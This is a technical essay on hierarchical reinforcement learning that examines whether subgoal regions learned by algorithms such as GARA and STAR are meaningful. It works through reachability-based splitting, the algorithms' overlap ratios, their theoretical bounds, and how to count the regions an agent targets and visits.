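# Reading the subgoals of a hierarchical reinforcement learning agent from the regions it targets and visits

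## Hierarchical agents, their subgoals, and what it would be for a subgoal to mean something

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the *agent*, learns by trial and error which behaviour earns reward. At each time step the agent observes the *state* of its environment and picks an *action*. The environment returns a new state and a number, the *reward*. The agent's *policy* is the rule that leads from states to actions, or more often to probabilities over actions. Training adjusts the policy to raise the expected *return*, a sum of future rewards in which later ones count for less:

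$$G_t = R_{t+1} + \gamma R_{t+2} + \gamma^2 R_{t+3} + \dots$$

Here the discount factor γ is at least 0 and below 1.

Hierarchical reinforcement learning splits the policy into levels. An upper level picks a subgoal every several steps, and a lower level chooses an action at each step to reach it. Peter Dayan and Geoffrey Hinton described a version of this in 1993 as "feudal" reinforcement learning, in which managers set subgoals and reward workers for achieving them.

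For some agents, the subgoals that the upper level picks, such as the key and then the locked door, may be a plan that a person could read. For others, the lower level would have gone to the door anyway, or "the door" is a name that the researcher supplied.

### A robot in a U-shaped maze

In *Goal Space Abstraction in Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning via Reachability Analysis*, Zadem, Mover and Nguyen (2023) trained agents in a U-shaped maze, which has two parallel arms joined at one end by a short stretch. The agent starts in one arm and has to find an exit in the other. The state consists of its position and velocity (x, y, v_x, v_y), the actions accelerate it in one of four directions, and the only reward comes at the exit. An agent with a single policy learns nothing about the task until it reaches the exit by chance. Straight-line distance doesn't help either, since a point just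 across the dividing wall is close in a straight line but far along the corridor.

*Why Does Hierarchy (Sometimes) Work So Well in Reinforcement Learning?* (Nachum, Tang and colleagues, 2019) used a corridor of the same shape with a body that is harder to control, a simulated four-legged robot whose actions are torques at its joints.

In the two-level design, a *high-level controller* observes the state every c steps and chooses a subgoal g. A *low-level controller* receives the state and g at every step and chooses the action. Nachum and colleagues set c to 10 in their standard agents, so the high-level controller makes 50 decisions in a 500-step episode. It learns from the environment's reward, summed over the c steps that each subgoal lasts. Each unit of its experience consists of the starting state, the subgoal, the summed reward, and the state c steps later.

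The low-level controller usually receives its own internal reward. In the goal-conditioned agents of Nachum and colleagues, this is the negative of the straight-line distance to the goal; in the agent of Zadem and colleagues, it depends on reaching the chosen subgoal. *Discovering Temporal Structure*, an overview of the field by Klissarov, Bagaria and colleagues (2025), describes disagreement about how to use this reward: Dayan and Hinton wanted lower levels to learn from it alone, some later systems mix it with the task reward, and others have no internal reward at all. The choice matters for reading the subgoals because a low-level controller rewarded only for reaching g has to respond to g, while one that receives the exit reward directly can learn to run the whole maze whatever subgoal it is given.

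### What the high-level controller can hand down

The simplest subgoal is a raw state, such as a particular position and velocity. HIRO, a 2018 algorithm that Zadem and colleagues used as a comparison, uses subgoals of this kind. Raw states are often more specific than the task needs. The robot has to get round the bend, but its exact speed may hardly matter.

A *goal region* is a set of states that the agent treats as one subgoal. In *Abstract Value Iteration for Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning* (2020), the user specifies the regions. For one task, in which a four-legged robot moves through a U-shaped corridor, there are four regions, at the start, each of the two turns, and the goal. Other algorithms learn a *partition*, a division of the whole state space into regions that do not overlap. GARA, the algorithm of Zadem and colleagues, learns its partition during training. *Reconciling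 Spatial and Temporal Abstractions for Goal Representation* (Zadem, 2024) tests STAR, a later algorithm that does the same, on harder control tasks.

A *latent goal* is a vector in a space that the agent has learned, and it can't be read directly as a place. *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), a general overview, describes one way to get such a space, called Hierarchical Self Play. Two policies, Alice and Bob, train as a pair. Alice sets targets and Bob tries to achieve them, while an encoder learns to map Bob's current state and the target to a short continuous vector, which serves as the subgoal. *Hierarchical Goal Abstractions via Learned Subset Relations* argues that a goal given as an observation can be too concrete, when it demands a pixel-level match, or too abstract, when the observation is ambiguous. It builds a latent space that orders goals from concrete to abstract.

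Finally, the high-level controller can choose an *option*, a low-level skill defined by a set of states where it may start, a policy, and a function that gives the probability of stopping in each state. The high-level controller passes down only a name for the skill, which may be just a number, such as 3.

Klissarov and colleagues treat all of these as different ways to identify a skill, but an outsider can learn much more from some identifiers than from others. An index carries no content. Some methods draw a latent code at random and train a second network to recover it from the agent's behaviour, which guarantees only that different codes correspond to distinguishable behaviours. A goal state at least describes an outcome. Subgoals in natural language are the most readable, though the low-level controller may carry out a sentence badly, or not at all, even when a person understands it.

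### Why mazes, and why anyone expected to read them

Goal regions in a maze are the easiest of these to draw, because two of the state's coordinates are the axes of a floor plan, and a region bounded by intervals in x and y is a box. Even in the small maze of Zadem and colleagues, though, a floor plan doesn't show the whole state. One of the regions that GARA found early in training was the top-left corner *with positive velocity*, so the drawing needed arrows as well as boxes. For a four-legged robot, a floor plan also omits the body's posture, and a latent goal doesn't provide a floor plan at all.

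A maze drawing is therefore clear partly because of the maze and the experimenter's choices. Nachum and colleagues defined their goals as relative x-y coordinates, which makes the subgoals readable by construction. They call this a naturally good representation for these tasks, and they fixed it to keep the learning of goals out of their comparison.

Researchers want readable subgoals for several reasons. Klissarov and colleagues contrast the forces at a robot's joints, which are hard to interpret, with skills such as "reach the stairs" and "descend to the first floor". A person could follow the agent's decisions at that level and object to the ones they dislike. *Interpretable Reinforcement Learning with Multilevel Subgoal Discovery* (2022) cites the many tasks in business and industry that call for interpretable models that can find subgoals. Nguyen suggests in *The intrinsic motivation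 of reinforcement and imitation learning for sequential tasks* (2024) that a robot that forms its own symbols for tasks might one day communicate with a human tutor in something like language. GARA belongs to this last research programme, and Zadem and colleagues call its regions interpretable. Their evidence is a drawing of the partition at three points in one randomly selected run. They did not test whether a person who saw the drawing could predict what the agent would do.

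Klissarov and colleagues are more reserved in their 2025 overview. They list interpretability among the benefits of hierarchy but caution that not every hierarchical algorithm delivers it, and their table of methods has columns only for exploration, transfer and credit assignment (working out which earlier decisions led to a result). They also write that it is still unclear how to define good structure. In the standard setting, where the state contains everything relevant to the future, an agent can always act optimally without subgoals. The task alone therefore doesn't determine how an agent breaks it down, and two agents could solve the same maze with quite different subgoals. Nachum and colleagues traced most of the benefit of hierarchy in their tasks to better exploration, which subgoals can provide without forming a sensible plan.

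Hierarchy now looks more useful for larger problems than for a single small maze. Discovering a decomposition can take more experience than solving the problem directly, and Klissarov and colleagues expect the effort to be worthwhile where horizons are long and many goals share structure, as for web agents, robots and open-ended games such as NetHack. They also count as hierarchical some systems that consist of one large network with only implicit goals, which leaves no explicit subgoal to plot. Mazes remain useful because a person can see the subgoal and check it against a floor plan.

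### Three senses of "meaning"

People who call a subgoal meaningful may have quite different properties in mind, and evidence for one property is often weak evidence for the others.

In the *reachability sense*, a subgoal means something if it marks states from which the agent can reach the same places. This is the idea behind GARA. Suppose one region covers the whole first arm of the U, and the low-level controller aims for the joining stretch. If the robot gets there in the time allowed from the near end of the arm but not from the far end, the region groups states with different roles. This test requires no human judgement, but it depends on what the low-level controller can reach at its current stage of training, so a region that fails now may pass after more training.

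*Dual Goal Representations* (2025) uses a related idea that does not depend on a particular controller. It describes a goal g by its temporal distance from every state, roughly the number of steps on the quickest route from that state to g. In a maze with K separate states, the goal becomes a list of K distances, one from each state.

Two points on opposite sides of the maze's dividing wall get very different lists, even when their x and y coordinates are close. The list records distances from other states to g, whereas GARA groups states by what can be reached from them. The representation depends only on the environment's dynamics and keeps enough information for an optimal goal-reaching policy.

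In the *control sense*, a subgoal means something if choosing it makes the low-level controller behave accordingly. If the robot is put in the same state twice and given two different subgoals, it should do two different things, each suited to its subgoal. But a subgoal may not fully specify what the robot should do. *A Survey of Temporal Credit Assignment in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2023) observes that a goal representation denotes an object and does not prescribe what to do about it. If the goal is a state, the agent might have to finish there or merely pass through, and papers often leave this undefined. A robot that goes through the joining stretch at full speed has achieved the subgoal if it only had to pass through, but not if it had to finish there. Determining which was required takes knowing the reward function used to train the low-level controller.

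In the *human sense*, a subgoal means something if a person's label for it identifies what it is for. For example, the label "the bridge" correctly names a region's location whenever the region covers the joining stretch. As an account of purpose, it also implies that the agent uses the region to get across. But a high-level controller might select the bridge mostly when the robot is already in the second arm, because aiming backwards slows the robot down before the exit. The label would still name the location correctly, but it would mislead anyone who took it to explain why the agent selects that region.

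One case in the overview shows how far these senses can separate. Paul and co-workers (2019) derived regions from recorded trajectories. Their method cuts each trajectory into equal consecutive portions, trains a classifier to tell from a state which portion it belongs to, corrects the labels so that they keep their order, and repeats until the labels settle. Klissarov and colleagues find the resulting partition of a robot maze intuitively meaningful to humans. In the same passage they say that current schemes of this type, which label subgoals in recorded data after the fact, give "limited transparency" into why particular states become subgoals or how those states steer the policy. (The remark concerns these schemes, and is not a verdict on hierarchical agents in general.) Both judgements can be right. In Paul's method the regions act through an extra reward for progress,

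$$r' = \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s),$$

where Φ(s) is the number of the region that the classifier assigns to state s. The partition shapes what the agent learns, but no high-level controller hands a region down as an instruction. A person can read the map easily, and there is no choice of subgoal behind it to explain.

### Where it aims, whether it gets there, whether the aim explains anything

A researcher can easily find out where a trained two-level agent aims by logging every subgoal the high-level controller chooses, because the subgoal is an explicit variable.

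An agent can solve the task without reaching the regions its subgoals target. If the reward is based on straight-line distance, a subgoal that the robot can never reach, such as a point inside a wall, may still pull it in a useful direction. Published maze maps that colour each region by how often the agent "visits" it can blur the difference between targeting a region and reaching it, since the robot may seldom enter a region it often targets, or may often cross a region on the way to somewhere else.

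The hardest of these questions is whether the subgoal explains the robot's behaviour, and a log of the regions targeted and reached is not enough to answer it. If the high-level controller always selects the exit region and the robot always gets there, the log fits two explanations equally well: the low-level controller follows its subgoals perfectly, or it has learned one route through the maze and ignores them. To tell which is true, someone has to give the low-level controller a different subgoal from the same state and see where the robot goes.

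## How goal regions are learned from reachability, and what that guarantees

The number of regions an agent targets depends on where their borders lie. GARA and STAR learn these borders during training. Both algorithms start with a very coarse partition and split a region in two when some of its states lead to the target and others don't. GARA has two levels and learned in small mazes. STAR adds a third level, which lets the same idea work for a four-legged robot (the "Ant") with a 30-dimensional state.

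### The reachability property

Take a region G where the agent stands and a region H it aims for. Let R_k(G, H) be the set of all states in which the agent can end up if it starts anywhere in G and the low-level policy aims for H for k steps. Zadem and colleagues require, for every pair of regions, that

$$R_k(G,H)\subseteq H \quad\text{or}\quad R_k(G,H)\cap H=\varnothing .$$

Either every state in G should lead into H or none should. If only some do, the algorithm should split G. For STAR, Zadem keeps only the first condition in the definition, that every state in G leads into H, and checks it for pairs of regions that followed one another in the last episode. The number of steps k is 30 in STAR and 5 in GARA. *Goal Space Abstraction in Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning via Set-Based Reachability Analysis*, a longer account of GARA by Zadem, Mover and Nguyen, explains that they chose 5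 because leaving a room takes roughly that many steps.

The formal definitions in that longer account and in the STAR paper refer to the *optimal* low-level policy. That policy is not available during training, so both algorithms test the property on the policy the agent has learned so far.

### GARA, from one region to several

GARA begins with a single region that contains the entire state space. The reachability property can't divide this region, since every state in it trivially leads to another state in it. GARA therefore makes the first split with DBSCAN, a standard clustering algorithm, which separates the states the agent has visited often from the rest. In the run that Zadem and colleagues illustrate, this split made the left half of the U-shaped maze into one region after about a thousand steps. GARA also falls back on clustering later, when the agent fails to reach the region it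 aimed for.

Some borders in a GARA partition therefore record where the agent had been by a certain point in training, not what it could reach from there. STAR also draws its first border between visited and unvisited states, after some initial exploration. A drawing of the finished partition doesn't distinguish these borders from the ones that came from a reachability check.

Once there are several regions, the high-level controller starts each episode by picking a target region using Q-learning, which keeps a table of estimated returns. Here the table has one entry for every pair of current region and target region. The low-level controller tries to reach the target until it arrives or five steps have passed, and then the high-level controller picks again. GARA stores where each attempt began, its target region and where it ended.

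After the episode, GARA trains the forward model on these records. The model is a network with two layers of 16 neurons that takes a state and a target region and predicts the state k steps later. GARA then checks each pair of regions from the episode and splits the start region of any pair that violates the property.

GARA splits only the start region of a transition, so the regions leading into it may then need splitting too. Suppose the agent goes from a hallway into a room and from the room to the exit, and GARA cuts the room in two because only its right half leads to the exit. The high-level controller can now target the right half, which may be reachable from only part of the hallway. GARA leaves the hallway unchanged until the agent has tried that transition in a later episode. Zadem and colleagues acknowledge that a newly refined partition may therefore violate the reachability property.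 They prefer this to splitting everything at once, because each split relies on an approximate model and could be a mistake.

### What STAR adds

When regions are coarse, the targets are far away. Early in training, a region may cover half the maze, and an untrained robot that has to reach it within a few steps will fail repeatedly. GARA cannot set an easier target, and Zadem reports that GARA could not solve even the simplest Ant task.

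STAR adds an agent, the Tutor, between the Commander and the Controller. The Commander selects a goal region every 30 steps. Every 10 steps, the Tutor selects a concrete state as an intermediate target, and it is rewarded for closeness to the centre of the Commander's region. At every step, the Controller selects the forces to apply at the joints to reach the Tutor's target. In a 500-step episode, the Commander makes 17 choices and the Tutor makes 50. For the reachability analysis, Zadem treats the Tutor and the Controller as one low-level policy that takes a region as input and acts for 30 steps.

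The Commander and the Tutor use only the features of the robot's state that a hand-written function picks out. These are x and y in the Ant Maze; x, y and the height z in Ant Fall, where the robot has to cross a chasm; and x, y and three orientation angles in a maze where the robot has to look at a camera. Two robots on the same spot in the Ant Maze are therefore in the same region even if one has toppled over, although they are unlikely to reach the same places in the next 30 steps.

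When STAR splits a region, it also edits the Commander's table of values. The piece that leads to the target gets the highest value any region had for aiming at that target, and the other piece gets the lowest. While exploring, the Commander restricts itself, where it can, to regions the analysis has found reachable. These are sensible ways to speed up learning, but they mean the Commander may target a region often partly because the reachability check favoured it, before the reward has had much influence.

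It is a little unclear which pairs STAR examines. Zadem describes a list of the goals visited in the last episode, but in the pseudo-code each entry in the list pairs the region where the robot stood with the region the Commander told it to aim for. The two versions agree only when the robot reaches the target region.

### Waiting for the policy to settle

Both algorithms wait before checking a pair of regions because the low-level policy changes throughout training. GARA analyses a pair only after the forward model's error for it has levelled off over several episodes. STAR waits until the last ten errors for the pair are all below a fixed threshold. The reasoning is that a network trained on the policy's behaviour can't predict that behaviour well while the policy is still changing.

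This proxy seems reasonable, but it detects predictability. A robot that gets stuck against the same corner on every attempt is easy to predict, so STAR would treat its policy as stable and draw borders that reflect the repeated failure. If the policy later improved, such a border could become pointless, and neither algorithm has a step that merges regions again.

### Checking a whole region at once

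A region contains infinitely many states, so the algorithm can't run the forward model on each of them, and a random sample might miss the few that don't lead to the goal region. GARA and STAR therefore use Ai2, a tool for proving safety properties of neural networks (Gehr, Mirman and colleagues, 2018, *AI2*). Ai2 takes a set of inputs and passes it through the network layer by layer. At each layer it replaces the true set of outputs with a simple shape that is certain to contain it, such as a box. The final shape is an *over-approximation*, which means it includes every output the network can produce for these inputs and possibly some that it can't.

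The extra points arise because a calculation with boxes ignores how units depend on each other. Suppose a network's input x lies between 0 and 1, two hidden units each copy x, and the output is the first unit minus the second. The output is always 0, but the box calculation records only that each unit lies between 0 and 1, so it puts the output anywhere between −1 and 1. More elaborate shapes called zonotopes track that both units depend on the same x and would give exactly 0 here, though they also lose precision in larger networks.

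If Ai2's shape lies entirely inside H, the forward model provably maps every state in G into H, though the robot itself may behave differently wherever the model is wrong. If the shape extends outside H, the model may send some states elsewhere, or the shape may be larger than the set of states the model reaches from G. *Incremental Data-Driven Policy Synthesis via Game Abstractions* (2025) deals with a similar problem by computing both an over-approximation of the reachable set and an under-approximation, which contains only regions that certainly belong to it. The difference between the two shows how much is still uncertain. GARA and STAR compute only the over-approximation, so they can't always distinguish an imprecise estimate from a mixed region.

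### One split, with numbers

The lower corridor of STAR's Ant Maze is 8 units wide and runs to the right from x = −4. Suppose G is the stretch with x from −4 to 12 and y from −4 to 4, and H is the bend after it, with x from 12 to 20 and the same y range. Suppose also, for illustration, that the forward model predicts that a robot aiming for H moves 8 units to the right in 30 steps, with y unchanged.

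The states in G then end up between x = 4 and x = 20. This reached box has an area of 16 × 8 = 128, and half of it lies inside H. Because the box is neither contained in H nor separate from it, the property fails and G must be split. Halving G at x = 4 restores the property. States in the right half end up between 12 and 20, inside H, and states in the left half end up between 4 and 12, reaching only the edge of H. The states in each new region behave alike when the robot aims for the bend.

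The example needs only one cut because the behaviour changes at the midpoint. If robots reached the bend only from x = 5 onwards, the piece from 4 to 12 would still be mixed. The algorithm would cut it at 8, and then cut the piece from 4 to 8 at 6. STAR stops when a piece is down to an eighth of the original volume, here 2 units of corridor, so the piece from 4 to 6 would stay mixed, at least until a later episode takes it up as a region of its own. Neither paper gives a rule for choosing which dimension to cut along. A first cut along y would have been useless, since both halves would still stretch from x = −4 to x = 12, and the recursion would then have produced four boxes where two are enough.

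The exact position of a line in a drawn partition therefore carries little information. A line can be a couple of units away from where the behaviour changes, and boxes can follow a slanted boundary only in steps. *Context-Sensitive Abstractions for Reinforcement Learning with Parameterized Actions* (2025) selects regions to refine by how heterogeneous they are and tries two ways of splitting them. One bisects the range of every variable, and the other clusters the region's states using recorded runs, so that the data determine where the border goes.

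### Two overlap tests that disagree

Ai2's sets are somewhat too large, so exact containment would rarely hold even for a good region. Both algorithms make do with a ratio of volumes. Write R̃ for Ai2's estimate of the reached set. The ratios are, as printed,

$$r_{\text{GARA}}=\frac{\mathrm{vol}(\tilde R\cap H)}{\mathrm{vol}(\tilde R)},\qquad r_{\text{STAR}}=\frac{\mathrm{vol}(\tilde R\cap H)}{\mathrm{vol}(H)} .$$

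GARA's ratio is the share of the reached set that lies inside the target, while STAR's is the share of the target that the reached set covers. Both algorithms treat a high ratio as "G reaches H" and a low ratio as "G doesn't reach H", and they split G if the ratio falls in between. STAR's thresholds are 0.7 and 0.01.

In the corridor example, GARA's ratio is 64/128 = 0.5, so GARA splits G if one threshold is below 0.5 and the other is above it. STAR's ratio is 64/64 = 1 because the reached box covers the whole bend. STAR would therefore accept G without splitting it, even though the robot falls short when it starts from half of G.

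The reverse error is also possible. Suppose the target is a 10 × 10 square and every state in G ends up in a 2 × 2 square inside it, so the property holds. GARA's ratio is 4/4 = 1, so GARA doesn't split G. STAR's ratio is 4/100 = 0.04, which lies between 0.01 and 0.7, so STAR splits G. Splitting can't raise the ratio above 0.04, because each half of G leads to some part of the same small square. If every split also halves the reached area, the ratio falls to 0.02 and then 0.01, at which point STAR would classify the pieces as not reaching the target, even though every state in them does.

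Oddly, a region also passes more easily under STAR's ratio when Ai2's estimate is less precise, because enlarging R̃ can only increase its overlap with H, and the volume of H is fixed. In GARA's ratio, extra volume outside the target lowers the score.

All of this follows from the printed formulas, and the program may compute something different. Zadem describes the acceptance test as a check that most of the reached states are in the target, which matches GARA's ratio. The explanation of the other threshold, that most of the target remains unreached, matches STAR's ratio. The denominator in the acceptance test could be a mistake. If it isn't, a cluster of small regions in one of STAR's maze maps might mark a place from which the robot lands very precisely, rather than a difficult passage.

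### The two theorems

Zadem proves two results for both GARA and STAR. Both hold when the world is deterministic (the same action in the same state always has the same outcome), the reward is bounded, and the policies at both levels are optimal. The reward is minus the distance to the exit.

The theorems concern the best route to the exit when the high-level controller can choose single states as subgoals, g₀, g₁, …, g_m, one every k steps. A partition is *reachability-aware* with respect to that route if it meets four conditions:

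- every state lies in the region assigned to it;
- different subgoals on the route lie in regions that don't overlap;
- each region on the route leads entirely into the next one within k steps;
- the reward varies by at most ε within the last region.

Theorem 2 states that if the initial partition already satisfies the first and last conditions, a finite number of refinements is enough to produce such a partition. The proof works backwards from the exit, starting with two regions, the last one and everything else. The next-to-last subgoal on the best route leads into the last region, so the proof separates out a set of states around that subgoal that all do the same. That set becomes the new target, and the step repeats for the subgoal before it. The process ends because there are only m subgoals.

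In this proof, the sets can have any shape and each cut is exactly right. STAR instead cuts regions into boxes with a minimum size, based on a learned model and a volume ratio, so the theorem doesn't apply to the program itself. The theorem also covers only the regions along the best route, so a side corridor can remain one large mixed region without violating it.

Refining a partition doesn't always solve the problem in related settings. *On the Optimality of Uncertain MDP Abstractions* (2026) proves that in noisy systems whose dynamics don't pull nearby states together, the set reached from a cell of a uniform grid always overlaps more than one cell. The abstract model therefore allows two incompatible descriptions of the same step, one in which the system certainly reaches the goal and one in which it certainly doesn't. This is consistent with Theorem 2, where the world is deterministic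 and a refinement shrinks the start region while leaving the target the same size. But GARA and STAR cut up former targets in later episodes, and every such cut makes a smaller target for the regions before it.

Theorem 1 is about how much the agent loses by aiming for regions instead of exact states. Let R_max be the largest distance the agent can cover in one step and B the largest distance between two states in the same region. If s₀ and s₀′ are the starting states of the two best routes, the difference between their values is at most

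$$|V_{\text{states}}(s_0)-V_{\text{regions}}(s_0')|\;\le\;\frac{1-\gamma^{mk+1}}{1-\gamma}\,\bigl(kR_{\max}+B\bigr).$$

The bracket limits how far apart the two routes can be at any moment. They begin each stretch of k steps in the same region, at most B apart, and end it in the same region. Halfway through, they can have moved k/2 steps each in opposite directions, which adds kR_max to the distance between them. The fraction in front sums this limit over the whole route with discounting.

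Suppose, for illustration, that the discount factor is 0.99, k = 30 and m = 16. The route then lasts 480 steps, almost a full episode, and the fraction is about 99.2. Suppose also that each region is one 8 × 8 block of the Ant Maze, so that B is about 11.3 (counting position only), and that the robot can cover 1 unit per step. The bound is then 99.2 × 41.3, or about 4,100. No two points in the 24 × 24 maze are more than 34 apart, so a robot that sat in the corner farthest from its goal for the entire episode would lose only about 3,370 compared with one that sat on the goal. This loss is smaller than the bound, so with these values the bound doesn't rule out any behavior.

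The bound is tighter for a slower robot. At 0.1 units per step, about the slowest the robot could move and still finish the 48-unit route in time, the bound drops to roughly 1,400. That still allows the two routes to be 14 units apart at every step, in a maze whose two arms are 16 units apart. Zadem's other bound, for partitions whose regions can be any size, is even looser, at about 16,500 for a robot moving 1 unit per step, before adding the term for ε.

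STAR may lose very little by using regions, but the theorem's bound is too loose to show this. The theorem also compares two optimal agents, so it doesn't cover whether training gets close to either one.

The construction supports a limited claim. If two states share a region that STAR or GARA has checked against a target H, then an approximate model of the low-level policy at the time sent them mostly to the same side of H's border. For STAR, even this depends on reading the acceptance test the way Zadem describes it in words. The region then has meaning in the reachability sense, relative to that policy, model and k.

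### When the next region depends on where the agent stands

The high-level controller learns as if the process over regions were *Markov*, meaning that the current region and the chosen target are enough to predict what comes next. This is true when the reachability property holds exactly and G leads into H, since the agent always ends up in H. When G doesn't lead into H, the property only ensures that the agent won't reach H from any state in G. From one state it may end up in a dead end and from another just short of H, in two different regions, but GARA still counts G as uniform.

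*Abstract Value Iteration for Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning* gives the example of a robot that can't reverse and has to drive from a doorway region into the room on its right. This is easy if the robot faces right, but much harder if it faces left, because it has to turn around first. The region is the same in both cases. Giving each heading its own region would take infinitely many regions, because heading is continuous. Position within a region matters too, since a robot near the edge is more likely to hit a wall than one in the middle.

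The paper also measures the problem. For each region, skill and next region, it takes the discounted probability of arriving from the best starting state in the region and from the worst. The largest such gap is ε_T, and it is 0 if the starting state makes no difference. The paper's performance guarantee requires

$$n\,\varepsilon_T<1-\gamma,$$

where n is the number of regions. With a discount factor of 0.99 and ten regions, ε_T has to stay below 0.001. In a deterministic world the discounted probability of arriving after N steps is γ^N, so a robot that needs five steps from one side of a region and six from the other already produces a gap of about 0.0095, more than nine times the limit. Like STAR's bound, this guarantee is mostly useful as advice on design: make regions small, and place them at bottlenecks that every route has to pass through.

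The experiments support the first half of that advice more clearly than the second. In mazes of nine and sixteen rooms, small regions at the doorways earned the highest discounted reward, while regions that covered entire rooms did poorly. With small regions in the middle of each room, the algorithm learned quickly but settled on a worse route, probably because the robot couldn't cut diagonally from one room to another. The algorithm also performed badly when it planned only once, without updating its estimate of where in each region the robot tends to arrive. In that version, the robot often got stuck at walls along a region's boundary.

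The regions in that work don't have to cover the whole maze, so the user can keep them all small. GARA and STAR instead divide up the entire space, so the parts they haven't refined yet are still large regions, the kind that did poorly in that work.

Cipollone, Iocchi and Leonetti (2025), in *Realizable Abstractions*, trace the difficulty to where an agent enters a region. In their example, a small grid world with three regions, the chance of crossing the first region into the third depends strongly on where the agent entered the first. They therefore make the high-level process depend on the previous region as well as the current one. An agent that has just come from the second region must have entered the first through their shared border, which narrows down where it can be. They don't include more than one earlier region because they judged that this would make the model much more cumbersome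 for little gain.

That would help in a maze with narrow openings. It wouldn't give the high-level controller the robot's heading in the doorway if the robot can enter from the same neighbouring region at different angles. Cipollone and colleagues also take the regions as given, so their method would have to be combined with something like GARA to learn the regions as well. Zadem lists non-Markov worlds as future work for STAR and expects them to need a record of history too.

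### Ordering goals instead of dividing the space

When STAR refines a region, the new regions lie inside the old one, but the partition keeps only the smallest pieces. After the cut at x = 4, the Commander can aim for the left or right part of the corridor, but no longer for the corridor as a whole.

*Hierarchical Goal Abstractions via Learned Subset Relations*, a 2026 proposal, keeps the broad goals alongside the narrow ones. It uses an energy function, which assigns a score to a combination of inputs, to learn a partial order over observations in which one goal can be a subset of another. For example, a robot that has reached the left part of the corridor has also reached the corridor. An agent can use whichever goal is specific enough for the task. In navigation and robotic manipulation, agents with this goal space succeeded more often and generalised better to new tasks than agents whose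 goals were plain observations.

The order describes which other goals count as achieved when a given goal is achieved. It doesn't group states by where a controller can go from them, so two states that satisfy the same broad goal may lead to different places. In the corridor example, the subset relation would place both halves under "the corridor", while the reachability check separates them because the robot reaches the bend from only one of them.

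## Counting which regions the controller targets

The high-level controller selects one region of the partition at each decision. A researcher can count these selections and colour each region on a floor plan by its count, producing a visit map. The colours depend on the controller's choices, but also on how finely the algorithm has divided the space, where episodes start and how long they run.

### From a frozen checkpoint to a coloured map

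The researcher first saves the agent at some point in training and switches off all learning. For STAR, this means freezing the partition as well as the policies, because STAR refines its partition after every training episode. Random exploration should be off too. STAR's Commander makes 99% of its choices at random at the start of training and 1% at the end, so a tally of early training decisions would mostly count random choices.

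The frozen agent then runs evaluation episodes. For each decision, the researcher logs the robot's exact state, the region that contains it, the region selected, and the state k steps later. The researcher then counts the entries for each region, divides by the total number of decisions, and uses the same colour scale for all the maps.

The log should have exactly one entry per decision. STAR's pseudo-code keeps a record of region pairs, but it adds the current pair at every time step and merges duplicates. This record is enough to choose which pairs to check for refinement, but not to calculate frequencies. Even without the merging, a target that lasted 30 steps would count 30 times.

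During training in the Ant Maze, Zadem draws a new target position at random for each episode, from anywhere in the maze's 24 × 24 square. In evaluation, the robot always starts in the same corner and heads for the same exit. A map from the evaluation episodes therefore shows how the Commander uses its regions on only one task, and the same Commander might use them quite differently on another.

### Three counts

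Let s_t be the state at step t of an evaluation episode, and let T_j be the region that the high-level controller selects at its j-th decision, made at step jk. The notation **1**[…] stands for 1 if the statement in brackets is true and 0 if it is false. Summing over all episodes,

$$N_{\text{target}}(G)=\sum_{\text{episodes}}\sum_j \mathbf 1[T_j=G],\qquad N_{\text{occ}}(G)=\sum_{\text{episodes}}\sum_t \mathbf 1[s_t\in G],$$

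$$N_{\text{trans}}(G,H)=\sum_{\text{episodes}}\sum_j \mathbf 1[s_{jk}\in G \text{ and } s_{(j+1)k}\in H].$$

The target count shows which regions the agent aims for, and the occupancy count shows where it spends its time. Occupancy is only indirect evidence of whether the agent reaches its targets, because the count doesn't record what followed each target. The transition count records where each attempt starts and ends, and it gives the arrival rate if the researcher also sorts the attempts by target. All three counts come from watching the agent, so they can't show whether the subgoal explains the behaviour.

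Counting the regions a controller targets can distinguish failures that look similar in counts of the regions the agent visits. *SUN* (Yang, Mustafin and colleagues, 2026) compares rules for choosing exploration goals when there is no reward. A rule selects a goal, and a policy that takes the goal as input tries to reach it. In the control tasks, the occupancy maps showed a similar failure to explore far from the starting state for two earlier methods, AdaGoal and DISCOVER. For one of these tasks, in which a car has to rock its way out of a valley, the paper also plots the goals each method selected. DISCOVER mostly chose goals close to the start, while AdaGoal chose distant states and skipped the ones in between.

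In two small grid worlds, Yang and colleagues knew exactly which cells the agent could reach, so they could count how often each rule selected an unreachable goal. A rule based only on novelty selected unreachable goals about eight times as often as one based on both novelty and reachability. A rule based only on reachability never selected them, but that was because it kept selecting the agent's current position.

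Researchers have also used transitions between regions to explain non-hierarchical policies. *Generation of Policy-Level Explanations for Reinforcement Learning* (2019) groups states in which the agent behaves similarly and draws the policy as a graph of these groups, with a probability on each arrow. *Intention-aware policy graphs* (2024) builds a similar graph over discrete states and assumes nothing about how the agent works internally.

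The 2019 method approximates each probability by averaging over the states in the source group. A transition count also averages, weighting each state by how often the agent made a decision there, and this can hide differences between states in the same region. For example, a robot might always reach the bend from the right half of a corridor and never from the left half. If three quarters of its attempts begin in the right half, the count gives a probability of 0.75. It would give the same probability if the skill failed a quarter of the time from every state in the corridor.

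### A split that changes the map but not the behaviour

Suppose the controller targets a region of area 64, one block of STAR's Ant Maze, in 40 of 100 decisions. The algorithm then splits the region in half, and the robot keeps moving as before. The controller now has to choose between the halves, and it targets one in 30 decisions and the other in 10.

| | Whole region | First half | Second half |
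|---|---|---|---|
| Area | 64 | 32 | 32 |
| Decisions out of 100 | 40 | 30 | 10 |
| Decisions per unit area | 0.63 | 0.94 | 0.31 |

On a map coloured by raw counts, both halves are paler than the region they replaced, as if the controller now targeted that part of the maze less often. Colouring the map by counts per unit area instead shows one half as a hot spot.

A common single-number summary is the *entropy* of the counts, which measures how evenly the decisions are spread. If p(G) is the share of decisions that region G receives, the entropy in bits is

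$$H=-\sum_G p(G)\log_2 p(G).$$

With the other 60 decisions held in one region, the entropy rises from 0.97 to 1.30 bits. In general, splitting a region that has a share p of the decisions, so that a fraction q of them go to one piece, adds p·h(q) to the entropy, where h(q) is the entropy of a two-way choice with probabilities q and 1 − q. Here the increase is 0.4 × 0.811, or about 0.325 bits. The added term is never negative, so if behaviour stays fixed, the entropy never falls as the algorithm refines its partition.

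Some researchers divide the entropy by its maximum, the logarithm of the number of regions, to get a figure between 0 and 1. In this example the maximum rises from 1 bit to 1.58 bits, so the normalised entropy falls from 0.97 to 0.82. Someone could therefore report from the same episodes that the controller had become less focused, using the raw entropy, or more focused, using the normalised entropy.

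In a real run of STAR, splitting a region may itself change the agent's behaviour, because the Tutor steers towards the centre of the selected region and each half has a new centre. The example leaves this out to isolate the effect of the counting.

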